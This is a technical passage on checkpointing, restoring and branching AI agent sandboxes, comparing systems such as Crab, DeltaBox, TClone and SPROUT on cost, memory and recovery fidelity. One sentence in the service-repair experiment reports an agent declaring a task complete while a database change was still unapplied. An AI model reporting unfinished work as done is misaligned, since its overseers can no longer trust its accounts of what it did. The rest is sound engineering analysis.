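If no later turn needs a running process, the harness doesn't have to save memory at all. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that removes sandboxes between actions and rebuilds them later from files. It does so only under these conditions:

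- The transcript and the record of progress are outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs in a new process and doesn't depend on a background program, network connection, shell session or Python session from an earlier action.
- All lasting changes are in directories that the system saves.
- The last action and every process it started have ended, and the system has recorded the result.

The developer's sandbox fails this test because of the web server and the `DEBUG=1` in the shell. TenonAgent keeps sandboxes like this running, which is a sensible default because an unnecessary wait uses some memory, whereas a bad restore can ruin the run.

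### How Crab pairs files with memory

Crab can pair files and memory from different turns, as long as the older part hasn't changed since Crab saved it. In the following sequence, F stands for saved files and P for saved processes, and the number gives the turn:

| Turn | What happens | What Crab saves | Latest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The sandbox starts | Files and processes | P0 and F0 |
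| 1 | The agent edits a file | Files | P0 and F1 |
| 2 | The agent reads a log | Nothing | P0 and F1 |
| 3 | The server's counter changes | Processes | P3 and F1 |
| 4 | The agent edits another file | Files | P3 and F4 |

To return to the end of turn three, Crab restores P3 and F1. The files from turn one are still correct because turns two and three didn't change any files. If Crab had missed a file change in turn three, it would restore P3 with outdated files, and nothing in the checkpoint would show the mismatch. The method therefore depends on detecting changes reliably.

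The text of a command doesn't reliably show its effects, so Crab uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to record when a process in the sandbox creates, deletes, renames or writes to a file. It also checks whether any process has started or exited since the last checkpoint, and reads the soft-dirty bits of the remaining processes to see whether their memory has changed. It ignores most short-lived changes. For example, a shell command usually starts a process that ends within the turn, and a restore doesn't need to bring that process back.

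Wu and colleagues compared Crab's decisions with manual labels for 2,063 turns from 100 Terminal-Bench tasks:

| | Turns with a real change | Turns that Crab reported | Changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 575 | 609 | 0 | 34 |
| Processes | 99 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

A typical false alarm was a file that the agent created and deleted within the same turn, which only causes an unnecessary but quick filesystem snapshot. A missed change would be much worse, so the zero miss counts are the most important result. The count is less certain for processes, because the sample has only 99 process changes. If Crab's true miss rate were 3%, a sample of that size would still contain no misses about one time in twenty. The labels also come from a single agent. Another agent might use programs that change files in less common ways, such as through memory mappings, which let a program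 change a file's contents without a write call for each change.

### Replaying stored responses to an older agent

If the agent runs inside the sandbox, Crab excludes the agent's process from this check. After a restore, Crab therefore has to bring an outdated agent up to date without letting it repeat any work.

Crab can do this because all the agent's requests to the model pass through it, and it keeps a copy of every request and response. In the "ab" example, the restored agent's memory ends after turn two, so it sends the turn-three request to the model again. Crab recognises the request and, instead of forwarding it, returns a substitute response built from the stored history. The original response would make the agent add "b" to the file again, but the substitute advances the agent's record without running that command. Crab repeats this until the agent has caught up with the files.

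The method works only if Crab can recognise the request that the restored agent sends. This could be harder if the agent puts the current time or a random identifier in every request. Running the agent outside the sandbox can avoid the problem, because a sandbox crash then doesn't affect the agent's memory.

### How often recovery works without the full state

Wu and colleagues measured how much a partial restore matters after a crash. They began with a pilot on 50 randomly chosen Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent using the iFlow-ROME model had solved without a crash. They crashed each run once at a random point and compared several ways of recovering. One version of the pilot replayed recorded model responses, and the other used the live model.

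The main study used 100 tasks for each of three agents, again chosen at random from those the agent could solve. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and iFlow-cli with iFlow-ROME worked on Terminal-Bench, and SWE-agent with MiniMax-M2.7 worked on SWE-bench. All the runs in the main study replayed recorded responses. The percentages show how many tasks still succeeded:

| What survived the crash | Pilot, replay | Pilot, live model | Claude Code | iFlow-cli | SWE-agent |
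|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history only | 6% | 28% | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Chat history and files | 48% | 34% | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Nothing, run restarted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crab's checkpoint | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the pilot kept only the chat history, the live model solved 14 tasks and the replay solved 3, because only a live agent can rebuild the missing state.

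With the files restored as well, however, the live model solved 17 tasks and the replay solved 24. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agent noticing that something is missing and trying to fix it, which moves the run further from the one that succeeded. This is plausible, since an agent that finds its server gone may reinstall or reconfigure things that were fine. A difference of seven tasks out of 50 could also be partly chance. Ordinary variation in the model's responses can't explain most of the failures, though, because the live model solved all 50 tasks when it restarted from scratch.

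SWE-agent's 100% with its files restored fits SWE-bench's grading, which checks the final code change and not running programs. Without its files, SWE-agent got 9%, so it was no better at coping with missing state in general, and the state its tasks needed was simply on disk.

These percentages measure how often a recovery preserves a success on tasks that the agent can solve, so they aren't comparable with ordinary benchmark scores, which also include tasks that it can't. Crab's 100% means that the benchmark's tests passed. Crab may still not have restored the sandbox exactly, because those tests wouldn't detect the loss of a variable that the rest of the run never used.

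Replay did better in the main study than its many possible problems would suggest. The restarted runs repeated every recorded command in a new sandbox, and all of them succeeded. Obstacles such as random directory names must have been rare in these tasks, or the recorded commands didn't depend on them.

### Tree search with three kinds of checkpoint

Tree search restores far more often than crash recovery does, so a flaw in the restore can affect many branches. DAPLab ran the same Monte Carlo tree search on Terminal-Bench using three backends for its StateFork interface, and compared them with 20 independent runs per task:

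| Method | What a restore brings back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent runs, best one kept | Nothing, since each run starts from a clean image | Under 30% of tasks solved after more than two hours |
| Tree search with Docker | Files | About the same as independent runs |
| Tree search with Podman and CRIU | Files and process memory, but not the terminal session | Worse than Docker |
| Tree search with Waypoint | Files, process memory and the terminal session | Level with independent runs in under ten minutes, and higher in the end |

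Podman with CRIU did worse than Docker even though it restored more. DAPLab attributes this to Podman's checkpoints taking longer and to the missing terminal session, which confused the agent. Every running program is gone after a Docker restore, and an agent can find that out fairly easily. With Podman, a server may still be running while the shell that started it has disappeared, so the agent's assumptions are partly right.

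The comparison doesn't show how much each reason contributed. Slow checkpoints alone would reduce the number of branches the search can try in a given time. To measure the effect of restoring terminal sessions, DAPLab would have to run Waypoint with and without it, at the same speed. Waypoint is also DAPLab's own system, so an independent test would be useful.

### Restoring the machine without the agent's memory

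Graviet and Shah found that independent attempts beat a search over full snapshots, the opposite of what they expected. They based their search on Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising states and returns to them to explore further. After a run failed, their system restored a promising Daytona snapshot from that run and started a new agent from it.

The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 on five Terminal-Bench tasks that the model solved on only some attempts. Each task's comparison was repeated five times, and each method could use a million tokens per repetition. Independent retry divided the tokens among three fresh attempts, while snapshot search used them for one initial run and up to two continuations from its snapshots. Graviet and Shah fixed the tasks and the procedure before looking at the final comparison.

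| Task | Solved by snapshot search | Solved by independent retry |
|---|---|---|
| `git-multibranch` | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| `extract-elf` | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| `custom-memory-heap-crash` | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| `code-from-image` | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| `large-scale-text-editing` | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All tasks | 6 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

Independent retry did better on all five tasks, so the difference on these tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. But five tasks are too few to say much about others.

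The snapshots themselves seem to have worked. In four cases, the initial run failed and a continuation from one of its snapshots succeeded. If those four are among the six successes in the table, the initial runs solved only two of the 25 cases. Fresh attempts solved the same tasks fairly often, which suggests that the initial runs had too few tokens. Graviet and Shah list the division of tokens among the reasons for the result. In a separate test on `extract-elf`, continuations rescued 67% of failed initial runs, while independent retries succeeded 38% of the time. On another task, `regex-log`, continuations rescued only 13%.

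Another reason for the poor result is that the new agent received the restored machine but not the transcript of the agent that had worked on it. It had to rediscover how the repository worked, how to run the tests and what the previous agent had been trying to do. In one run that Graviet and Shah examined, this kind of continuation used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, whereas a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 over 11 steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a harness restored the sandbox and the transcript together.

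Restoring everything also preserves mistakes. If the snapshot contained a plausible but wrong solution, the new agent often kept working around it instead of questioning it. The system also chose some poor snapshots because it relied on signs of activity, such as edited files, that don't necessarily mean progress. Early versions treated installing a package, or the agent's claim to have finished, as strong evidence of progress.

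For `extract-elf`, all four continuations succeeded when the new agent started from a saved Git diff or replayed commands, while continuations from full snapshots often ran out of tokens. Most of the useful progress was in the repository, so restoring the rest of the machine added little.

Graviet and Shah built their service-repair task, with its SQLite database outside the Git repository, to show the opposite case. They made a snapshot partway through and gave each new agent 200,000 tokens:

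| What the new agent started with | Tasks solved | Files from the earlier run |
|---|---|---|
| The original task | 0/5 | None |
| The original task plus a saved Git diff | 0/5 | Changes to the repository |
| The full snapshot | 4/5 | Repository and database |

The successful agents used only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. The agent that failed also had the database, but it declared the task complete without applying one remaining change to the database. A transcript or a short note from the previous agent might have prevented this.

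The result shows that a Git diff can miss progress that an agent can't easily recreate. It doesn't separate the effect of restoring disk from that of restoring memory, since the database is an ordinary file. Graviet and Shah designed the task to require the database, so the result can't show how often real tasks depend on such a file.

Graviet works for Daytona, which has an interest in showing that snapshots are useful. That is a reason for some caution about the task they built themselves, but it also makes the 17 to 6 result more credible, because that result is bad for Daytona's product.

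### How to test a restore for silent loss

A harness developer can find many of these problems before a long experiment by comparing the state before and after a restore, then checking that a known action still has the same result.

CRIU's developers test their software in a similar way. According to CRIU's *ZDTM test suite*, the tests include many small programs. Each one sets up a known state, for example by opening a file or putting data in a pipe, and checks whether that state is still there after a checkpoint and restore. The test script also lists every process's open files and areas of memory. Vagin (2016), in *[PATCH] zdtm.py* added each memory area's permissions to this list, because two areas at the same address can differ in whether a program may write to them.

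In the running example, the developer could test a restore like this:

1. Bring the sandbox to the state after turn ten. Record hashes of the project and package files, the list of processes, the server's counter and the shell's variables.
2. Write a small file without forcing it to disk, and immediately take the snapshot.
3. In the original sandbox, send the server one request and record the reply. The counter should now be at 8.
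4. Change as much as possible. Delete a source file, upgrade the package, set `DEBUG=0` and stop the server.
5. Restore the snapshot and compare everything with the records from step 1.
6. Send the same request. The reply should be the same as in step 3, and the counter should again be at 8.

Without step 4, a restore that does nothing would pass the comparison. Step 2 tests for data that was still in memory. E2B warns that if users restart a sandbox from only the disk part of a snapshot, they should consider any file lost if the agent wrote it without forcing it to disk. The transcript would still show that the agent had written the file.

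The comparison in step 5 finds missing files and processes, but it can't check everything a program has in memory. The request in step 6 checks some of the rest, because the server needs its code, database connection and counter to answer correctly. The developer should choose actions that depend on the state the agent will need. E2B's documentation has a small example of the same idea, which writes a file and starts a background process, pauses the sandbox without saving its memory, and then shows that only the file is still there.

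CRIU has a limited check for files that changed after the memory was saved. According to *Google Summer of Code 2020* (Bharadwaj, 2020), CRIU used to compare only file sizes, so it missed edits that left the size unchanged. It now also compares either a checksum or the build ID, an identifier stored inside compiled programs and libraries. The check covers only files that the saved processes have open, so it would miss a change to `app.py`.

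Taking a snapshot can change how the program runs afterwards, so a restore test needs controls. CRIU's test suite can run its programs without a checkpoint, to show that the tests themselves work. It can also checkpoint a program and let it continue without a restore, or checkpoint and restore it many times in a row, which may reveal damage that builds up gradually.

Guo and colleagues used a control like this when they tested Planarian with an agent that played computer games. With rollbacks, the agent scored 15 times as high in Mario as it did without Planarian. Because snapshots might affect the game's timing, they also ran a version that took snapshots but never rolled back. It scored higher than the version without snapshots but lower than the full system. Comparing the full system only with the version without snapshots would therefore have overstated the benefit of rollbacks.

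The test can also leave traces, such as caches and temporary files from a project's test suite, that an agent might find later. During a tree search, DeltaBox checkpoints the sandbox before running the tests, records the result and then restores the sandbox. A developer can do the same, or run the test in a branch and delete the branch afterwards.

A restore test works best with fixed commands and no live model, because a capable agent may notice that the server is missing, restart it and finish the task. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the restore had worked.

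## What does it cost to branch many trajectories?

A faithful restore can still be too slow, or take too much memory, to use at every branch point. The developer with the broken web application wants perhaps three versions of turn eleven, and almost any method can manage that. A tree search may restore dozens of times per task, and a training step may start hundreds of attempts. Five quantities give a rough estimate of the time:

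- N is the number of branches from one point.
- B is the time to start a fresh sandbox and the programs it needs.
- P is the time to rerun the commands in the prefix.
- S is the time to save a snapshot.
- R is the time to start one branch from the snapshot.

Replay takes N × (B + P), because every branch repeats the start-up and the prefix. A snapshot takes S + N × R. The two are equal when

N = S / (B + P − R)

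and with more branches than that, the snapshot is faster. If R is as large as B + P, the snapshot never catches up.

Suppose the developer's sandbox takes 5 seconds to start and the commands from turns one to ten take 25 seconds, while saving a snapshot takes 2 seconds and restoring it takes 1. Creating three branches takes 90 seconds with replay and 5 with a snapshot, and the snapshot is faster even for a single branch. If start-up and commands together took only 1.2 seconds, the snapshot would be faster only for more than ten branches.

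The states a search will revisit usually aren't known in advance, so it saves many that it never uses. With C checkpoints and N restores, the total overhead of snapshots is C × S + N × R, which is less than that of replay only if N / C is greater than S / (B + P − R).

If a program uses M gigabytes of memory, running N branches as complete copies takes N × M gigabytes. With copy-on-write, the total is about M + N × D, where D is the memory that each branch changes. D grows as the branches run, so a measurement taken right after a fork understates how much memory they will eventually need.

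### One tree search on six systems

Dong and colleagues measured these quantities for their DeltaBox sandbox and five alternatives. They recorded tree searches on SWE-bench Verified tasks and replayed the checkpoints and restores on each system. A search of 30 iterations made 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores on average. Multiplying those counts by the mean times gives the cost of one search:

| Method | Mean save | Mean restore | All saves | All restores | Total |
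|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded commands | One 0.3 s copy per search | 14.2 s | 0.3 s | 395 s | About 395 s |
| Incremental Firecracker snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms | 17 s | 71 s | 88 s |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | 22 s | 18 s | 40 s |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 28 s | 12 s | 40 s |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms | 15 s | 17 s | 32 s |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 0.29 s | 0.05 s | 0.3 s |

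E2B and CubeSandbox perform equally well here only because this search saves and restores about equally often. E2B would be better for a search that restores more than it saves, and CubeSandbox for one that mostly saves. Incremental Firecracker snapshots save faster than either, but each restore first has to merge the diffs from all earlier states on that path through the tree.

With E2B's times, the condition above requires about one restore for every 13 checkpoints. The recorded searches restored slightly more than once per checkpoint, far above that ratio, so snapshots are clearly the better choice for them. A run that saves after every turn and restores only once, after a crash, could easily fall below the required ratio if the agent has to wait for each save.

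In the replay runs, copying files took 4% of the 14.2 seconds, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and rerunning the commands took 51%. B and P were therefore about 7 seconds each. A harness could avoid most of the start-up time by taking a single snapshot of the agent just after its indexes load, then restoring it for each branch and replaying only the commands. With E2B's restore time, the search would take about 215 seconds, which is still far longer than it takes when saving at every step.

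After the virtual machine resumes, the wait for the agent's first response takes up 61% of E2B's restore time and 54% of CubeSandbox's. DeltaBox has no such wait because it keeps the virtual machine running and replaces only the agent's process and file layers. Its restore takes 1.86 milliseconds, including 1.34 for the fork.

### What hides behind the model's response

Much of this work need not delay the agent, because the harness can save the sandbox while the model generates a response. Dong and colleagues found that DeltaBox's checkpoints always finished before the response did, so they added no delay. Checkpoints that combined CRIU with copied files took 568 milliseconds each but delayed the agent by only 91. This overlap reduced the delay from those saves from 15 seconds per search to 2.4, and restores accounted for most of the remaining overhead.

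In the DeltaBox experiments, the agent runs inside the sandbox, so a restore must finish before the next iteration can begin. With a harness outside the sandbox, the model can start its next response before the restore finishes, because it needs only the transcript. Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, uses the time the model spends responding to fork sandboxes as well as save them.

How much a faster snapshot helps therefore depends on how long the model takes to respond. In a tree search on nine Terminal-Bench tasks, Podman's full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's incremental ones, and its forks took twice as long. The whole search was only 9% slower with Podman, because every node called the model twice and most of the snapshot work ran while the search waited for the model. When an ordinary agent took a snapshot after each tool call, full snapshots added 20% to the time on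 the same kind of task, and Planarian's added 1%. On 16 build and configuration tasks from DevOps-Gym, full snapshots added 59% and Planarian's added under 3%.

DeltaBox's largest end-to-end gains also come from searches with short waits for the model and tools. Dong and colleagues replayed 12 searches that used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model running on their own hardware. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. If E2B's 40 seconds of saving and restoring was 41.5% of a search, the model and tools together took less than a minute, or about two seconds per iteration. With a model that needs 20 seconds per iteration, the same 40 seconds would be about 6% of the search.

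### What happens with 64 sandboxes on one machine

Timings for a single sandbox don't account for competition for the disk. Wu and colleagues ran multiple CRIU dumps at the same time on a cloud server with 128 processor cores and fast local disks. Sixteen dumps of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, 64 dumps of 128 MB took 7.8 seconds, and 64 dumps of 1 GB took 47 seconds. The total write speed was between about 1 and 1.6 GB per second in these tests, so the time depended mainly on how much data all the sandboxes wrote together.

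Agents on a busy host can easily exceed that rate. In the Terminal-Bench runs Wu and colleagues recorded, half of all turns took less than 3.34 seconds. Checkpointing 100 sandboxes after every turn produced a median of 17 requests per second. An agent program alone typically occupies about 185 MB, so full dumps would amount to roughly 3 GB per second, not counting any processes the agent had started.

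Wu and colleagues measured the effect on whole tasks. They replayed recorded Claude Code runs with one crash in each and varied the number of sandboxes on the host:

| Sandboxes on the host | No crash, no checkpoints | Crab | Full checkpoint every turn | Restart after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 107 s | 108 s | 107 s | 160 s |
| 32 | 106 s | 108 s | 146 s | 166 s |
| 64 | 111 s | 111 s | 340 s | 169 s |
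| 96 | 126 s | 127 s | 476 s | 201 s |

Full checkpoints after every turn added no measurable time with 16 sandboxes, but they made tasks take 3.06 times as long with 64 and 3.78 times as long with 96, which is much worse than having no checkpoints and restarting after a crash. A developer who tests a checkpoint system with only a few sandboxes could miss this slowdown.

The slowdown also depends on the task. On SWE-bench, where agents rarely leave a program running, full checkpoints added almost no time even with 96 sandboxes, because nearly all the work was taking quick ZFS snapshots.

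### Turns that need no checkpoint

Crab avoids most of the disk traffic by saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Wu and colleagues report how often it had to save anything:

| Agent and benchmark | Nothing to save | Files only | Files and processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 87% | 5% | 8% |
| iFlow-cli, Terminal-Bench | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 75% | 25% | Almost none |

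For Claude Code, this meant 1,155 full checkpoints in 14,335 turns. DeltaBox's simpler check for read-only commands gives a similar share. Dong and colleagues found that 77% of the checkpoints in their searches followed such commands.

Detecting changes takes time too. Crab's check took a median of 31 to 72 milliseconds per turn, depending on where the agent ran and how full the host was. The check is well worth doing when it avoids a dump that takes most of a second, especially as it runs while the model is working. It would make less sense before a checkpoint that takes 11 milliseconds.

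Most of the remaining checkpoints finished while the agent waited for the model to respond. Half took 0.1 seconds or less and 99% took at most a second, while the median wait was 1.8 to 3.7 seconds, depending on the agent. With 64 sandboxes on the host, 95% of tasks lost at most 0.44% of their time to unfinished checkpoints, and this limit rose to 3.65% with 96 sandboxes.

Faster models would shorten the wait and make checkpoints more frequent. To test this, Wu and colleagues cut waiting times to 20–60% of their original length on a host with 96 sandboxes. Delays became much more common. Crab then gave priority to saving sandboxes whose response had already arrived, which reduced the median delay by up to 41.6% compared with handling requests in order.

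Forking also takes less work when a turn leaves the sandbox unchanged. In a simulation on SWE-bench tasks, a small model guessed the next action and Crab ran it in a fork while the main model was still responding. Because most turns changed nothing, 58% of fork requests could reuse the previous fork. The guesses were right about half the time, and the median task time fell from 224 to 206 seconds.

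### How many tokens branching saves

A snapshot also saves the model from generating the shared prefix again for each branch. Wu and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning rollouts. The agent completed one rollout, and further branches started from a random point along it. Crab used 40.0% fewer tokens with one branch and 64.2% fewer with five than rollouts that each repeated the shared prefix.

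The savings from reusing a prefix depend on its share of a full run's tokens, f, and the number of branches added to the first run, K. Reuse replaces K + 1 full runs with one full run and K shorter ones, which saves K × f / (K + 1) of the tokens. If f is 75%, the formula gives savings of 38%, 50%, 56%, 60% and 63% for one to five branches. Wu and colleagues measured 40.0%, 48.7%, 56.5%, 58.0% and 64.2%. The saving cannot exceed f, so branches that start early in a run save little however many there are.

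A snapshot mainly saves time compared with rerunning recorded commands and reusing the saved transcript, because neither approach requires the model to generate the prefix again.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present *SPROUT*, a system that saves the whole disk after every turn. When an attempt fails, the model reads the test results, chooses an earlier turn and writes a new first step from there. They report that on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, SPROUT solved more tasks than making four fresh attempts at each one, while using 32% to 52% as many tokens, depending on the model.

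Part of that saving comes from skipping tasks the model had already solved, which doesn't require snapshots. The baseline made four fresh attempts at every task, including those the model solved the first time, whereas SPROUT branched only after a failure. Kimi K3 solved 72% of tasks per attempt, so retrying only the failed tasks would have cut its baseline from 4.6 billion tokens to about 2.1 billion, assuming that failed tasks used as many tokens as the others. SPROUT's 1.5 billion tokens are about 70% of that reduced baseline, compared with 32% of the original.

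The guidance also matters more than the restore, because restoring a state helps little if the model then repeats its mistake. When Liu and colleagues restored the same kinds of checkpoint with GPT-5.6 Luna but left out the suggested first step, the branches used 210 million tokens and solved about four additional tasks. With the suggestion, they used 262 million tokens and solved about 45 additional tasks.

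An agent can also save tokens by calling a restore function instead of cleaning up by hand. In the run where Claude Opus 4.6 struggled with a stuck QEMU process, undoing mistakes took half of the 28,700 tokens. Wu and colleagues estimate that replacing each clean-up with a one-second rollback would have shortened the run from 434 to 307 seconds. In a second run, which sorted documents into folders, clean-up took 36% of the tokens but only 3% of the time. Both results are calculated from recorded runs, and an agent that had a restore function might use it differently.

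### Memory and storage in a deep search

DeltaBox can restore an agent's process in 1.86 milliseconds because it keeps frozen copies of the process, but these copies gradually fill the memory. Dong and colleagues found that memory use rose to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints and kept rising until the virtual machine ran out of memory. An average step changed 12.2% of process memory, so 28 checkpoints would be expected to raise memory use to about 4.4 times its starting level, close to the measured figure.

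Discarding old copies adds very little time. A restore from the CRIU dump took 9.29 milliseconds on average, so even if DeltaBox discarded every copy, a search with 27.8 restores would take only about 0.2 seconds longer. That figure may understate the delay, because timing stops when the agent resumes, before most of its memory has loaded, and recent dumps are often still in the host's file cache. Restores also slow down as the chain of incremental dumps grows, so DeltaBox merges long chains in the background.

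Deleting the dumps themselves is riskier because Monte Carlo tree search can return to a state it hasn't visited for a long time. If that state's dump is gone, the restore fails and the search's statistics don't change, so the search may keep selecting the same state until it runs out of iterations. DeltaBox avoids this by keeping the dump of every state the search can still select. This rule, together with skipping read-only commands, kept memory use roughly flat.

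The option to copy a new branch's pages in advance, by contrast, raised memory use more than fivefold.

The disk space needed depends mainly on whether each checkpoint includes memory. Liu and colleagues gave each DeepSWE sandbox 8 GB of memory, and an attempt with Kimi K3 took about 115 steps, so a full memory snapshot after every step would take around 900 GB per attempt. SPROUT saves only the disk blocks written during each turn. It can leave out memory because its harness forbids background processes, so nothing in memory has to survive between turns. The harness would therefore not allow the web server in the running example.

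Stacking many small layers slows reads from the lowest one. Huang and colleagues, who built TClone, measured how long OverlayFS took to read from a 1 MB file in the lowest layer when the data wasn't cached. The time rose steadily from 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers to 5.7 milliseconds with 50. Reading files that the branch had already copied into its own layer took about 1.4 milliseconds at any depth.

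### Starting many branches at once for training

When reinforcement learning starts many branches from one state, they need less memory because they all share the same frozen copy. Dong and colleagues measured 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per branch with DeltaBox, for up to 64 branches at a time. In a fuller test, where every branch had to read back 64 MiB of inherited memory and verify it, DeltaBox finished 10.4 to 24.7 times faster than E2B and CubeSandbox.

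In the simplest kind of training, the GPUs wait until all the sandboxes are ready. Dong and colleagues calculate the share of time that the GPUs are busy as

occupation = (generation + training) / (sandbox creation + generation + training)

where generation is the time the model spends producing the rollouts. They measured generation and training with a model of 7 billion parameters on four GPUs and inserted each system's creation time. With 16 and 64 rollouts, the formula gives 95% to 97% for DeltaBox, 66% to 67% for E2B and 47% to 57% for CubeSandbox.

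Training can also run at the same time as the rollouts, so the GPUs don't wait for sandboxes. The rollouts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Dong and colleagues estimate how many versions behind the rollouts are by dividing creation plus generation time by training time, and they aim for less than 1. With 64 rollouts, DeltaBox reaches 0.81, E2B 1.58 and CubeSandbox 2.71. With 16 rollouts, all three miss the target because each training step is shorter.

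These results depend heavily on the rollouts being short. Training on 64 rollouts took 4.51 seconds, and the published ratios imply that generation took a little over 3 seconds. Creating the sandboxes took roughly 0.3 seconds with DeltaBox, 4 with E2B and 9 with CubeSandbox. Rollouts on long coding tasks take much longer. In the SPROUT experiments, an ordinary training step with 256 attempts took 3.77 hours. Even at CubeSandbox's rate, creating 256 sandboxes would take about 36 seconds, or 0.3% of the step.

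For long tasks, the larger saving comes from not repeating prefixes. With SPROUT, Liu and colleagues replaced eight fresh attempts per task with two fresh attempts and three branches from each, and the training step fell from 3.77 to 2.28 hours. Some of the difference may come from how SPROUT guides its branches, since a branch that starts with a good first step may also finish sooner.

The BunshinRL paper (Huang et al.) notes that slow forks can cancel the time saved by reusing a prefix, and that memory limits how many environments can run at once. In the model above, reuse saves time only while R is smaller than B + P, and every stored prefix takes memory that another rollout could have used.

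A system that reuses prefixes between separate runs also has to recognise when two sandboxes are in the same state. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 248 coding runs:

| How the system compares states | Runs that could reuse a state | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Identical transcript and tool calls | 0.8% | Under 0.001 ms |
| Matching sequence of tool calls | 3.2% | 0.002 ms |
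| Summary of recorded file changes | 14.1% | 0.2 ms |
| Hash of every file in the workspace | 36.7% | 79 ms |

Two agents seldom run exactly the same commands, even when they end up with the same files. Comparing files therefore finds far more matches than comparing commands, but hashing the whole workspace of hundreds of sandboxes at once would put a heavy load on the disk. SPROUT uses the summary as a compromise.

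### Live forks of desktops and chip-design tools

Heavier programs make snapshots slower and sharing more valuable. Huang and colleagues tested TClone with desktop agents on an ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory. TClone copied a desktop up to 4.9 times faster than KVM, which clones the whole virtual machine, and up to 3.4 times faster than CRIU. Whole tasks, including calls to GPT-5.5, ran up to 1.9 times faster than with KVM and 1.5 times faster than with CRIU. These speedups are smaller because TClone doesn't shorten the model calls. If the copying and whole-task figures come from similar tasks, cloning took about 60% of the task time with KVM and just under half with CRIU.

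With 16 copies, CRIU needed more than 50 seconds and about 14 GB, while TClone needed about 10 seconds and 9 GB. When Huang and colleagues switched on TClone's improvements one at a time, running CRIU's restores in parallel helped somewhat, but most of the gain came from sharing memory and from letting the branches start before the dump to disk had finished. Most of the remaining work is reading the records of every process, and the browser workspace in that test had 168 processes.

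Guo and colleagues used NVIDIA's TimeTravelContainer to copy a running session of Innovus, a chip-design program. A live fork took 1.03 seconds for one design and 3.01 for a larger one. Using Innovus's own save feature and loading the saved state into a new process took 86.5 and 185.7 seconds, so the fork was 84 and 62 times faster. For the smaller design, saving took 11.4 of the 86.5 seconds. A harness that starts six branches needs to save only once, so each branch after the first takes 75.1 seconds, about 73 times as long as a fork.

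Memory savings shrink as the branches do more work. Right after the fork, six branches of the larger design used 14.0 GB, compared with 50.1 GB for separate copies, a saving of 72%. After each branch had run some checks and made three edits, the branches used 40.9 GB, compared with 62.4 GB for separate copies, a saving of 34%. A host with 32 GB could have held all six branches at first but would have run out of memory later.

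Guo and colleagues' second test fits the simple cost model almost exactly. An agent repeatedly changed a chip layout and checked it with KLayout, which normally reloads the layout for each check. For their largest design, one check took 8,527 seconds the ordinary way and 49.3 seconds in a fork of a program that had already loaded the layout, which made the fork 173 times as fast. Ten checks with forks took 9,032 seconds, including the initial load. Subtracting 493 seconds for the ten checks leaves 8,539 seconds for the load, about the same as one ordinary check. Forking was therefore 9.4 times as fast over ten checks, and would be about 63 times as fast over 100. On seven small layouts, which load quickly, forks were only about twice as fast. None of these times include the language model.

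### Why the reported ratios can't be ranked

Each speed-up has a different baseline and a different program to copy:

| System | Reported speed-up | Compared with | What the test copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | About 230 times, for a restore | E2B | A single-threaded Python agent |
| TClone | Up to 4.9 times, for a copy | KVM | A desktop with many processes |
| TimeTravelContainer | 84 times, for a copy | Saving and reloading in Innovus | A 5 GB chip-design session |
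| Planarian | 10 times, for snapshots during a search | Podman's full snapshots | A container with command-line tasks |

TimeTravelContainer's 84x speedup is measured against reloading a chip design, which is much slower than cloning a desktop, so it doesn't show that TimeTravelContainer is faster than TClone. TClone might also be much faster than the reload on the same Innovus session.

The systems in DeltaBox's comparison provide different amounts of isolation. E2B and CubeSandbox give every branch its own virtual machine, while DeltaBox puts all branches of a task in one. Part of DeltaBox's speed comes from omitting the virtual machine boundary between branches, which some users need. Its fastest path also doesn't support agents with several threads or running child processes.

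Settings can change the result even for a single product. Dong and colleagues cite E2B's figure of about 4 seconds to save each gigabyte of memory, but they measured 1.07 seconds per checkpoint on their own installation with incremental snapshots. A fair ranking would use the same program, hardware and number of sandboxes for every system, and stop timing at the same event, such as the first correct reply from the restored web server.

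## Does a branch show what would have happened?

Once branching is practical, the developer can use it to run experiments. The application stopped working after the upgrade on turn eleven, but the agent might have broken it whatever it did after turn ten. So the developer restores turn ten, has the agent edit `app.py` to suit the installed version of the package, and lets the run continue. This time the application works. To judge what this result shows, the developer needs an exact statement of the claim being tested.

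Let s be the saved state after turn ten, a the edit and b the upgrade. The policy is the model with its settings and harness, which together determine how likely each next response is. After a or b, the same policy continues until the run ends, and a test decides whether the application works. The claim concerns the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(success after a from s) − P(success after b from s)

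The alternative has to be a specific action, because "leaving the package alone" isn't a command, and editing `app.py` might succeed more often than reinstalling the old version.

The formula describes averages, but the developer may want to know whether one particular run would have succeeded with the same random draws. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) separate these two questions in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Answering the question about a particular run requires exact replay, with every source of randomness controlled. Comparing success rates requires only that restored runs have the same distribution of outcomes as the original. With a live model, the question about a particular run may have no definite answer. After the edit, the model reads a transcript that never existed in the original run, so nothing recorded there determines its next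 response.

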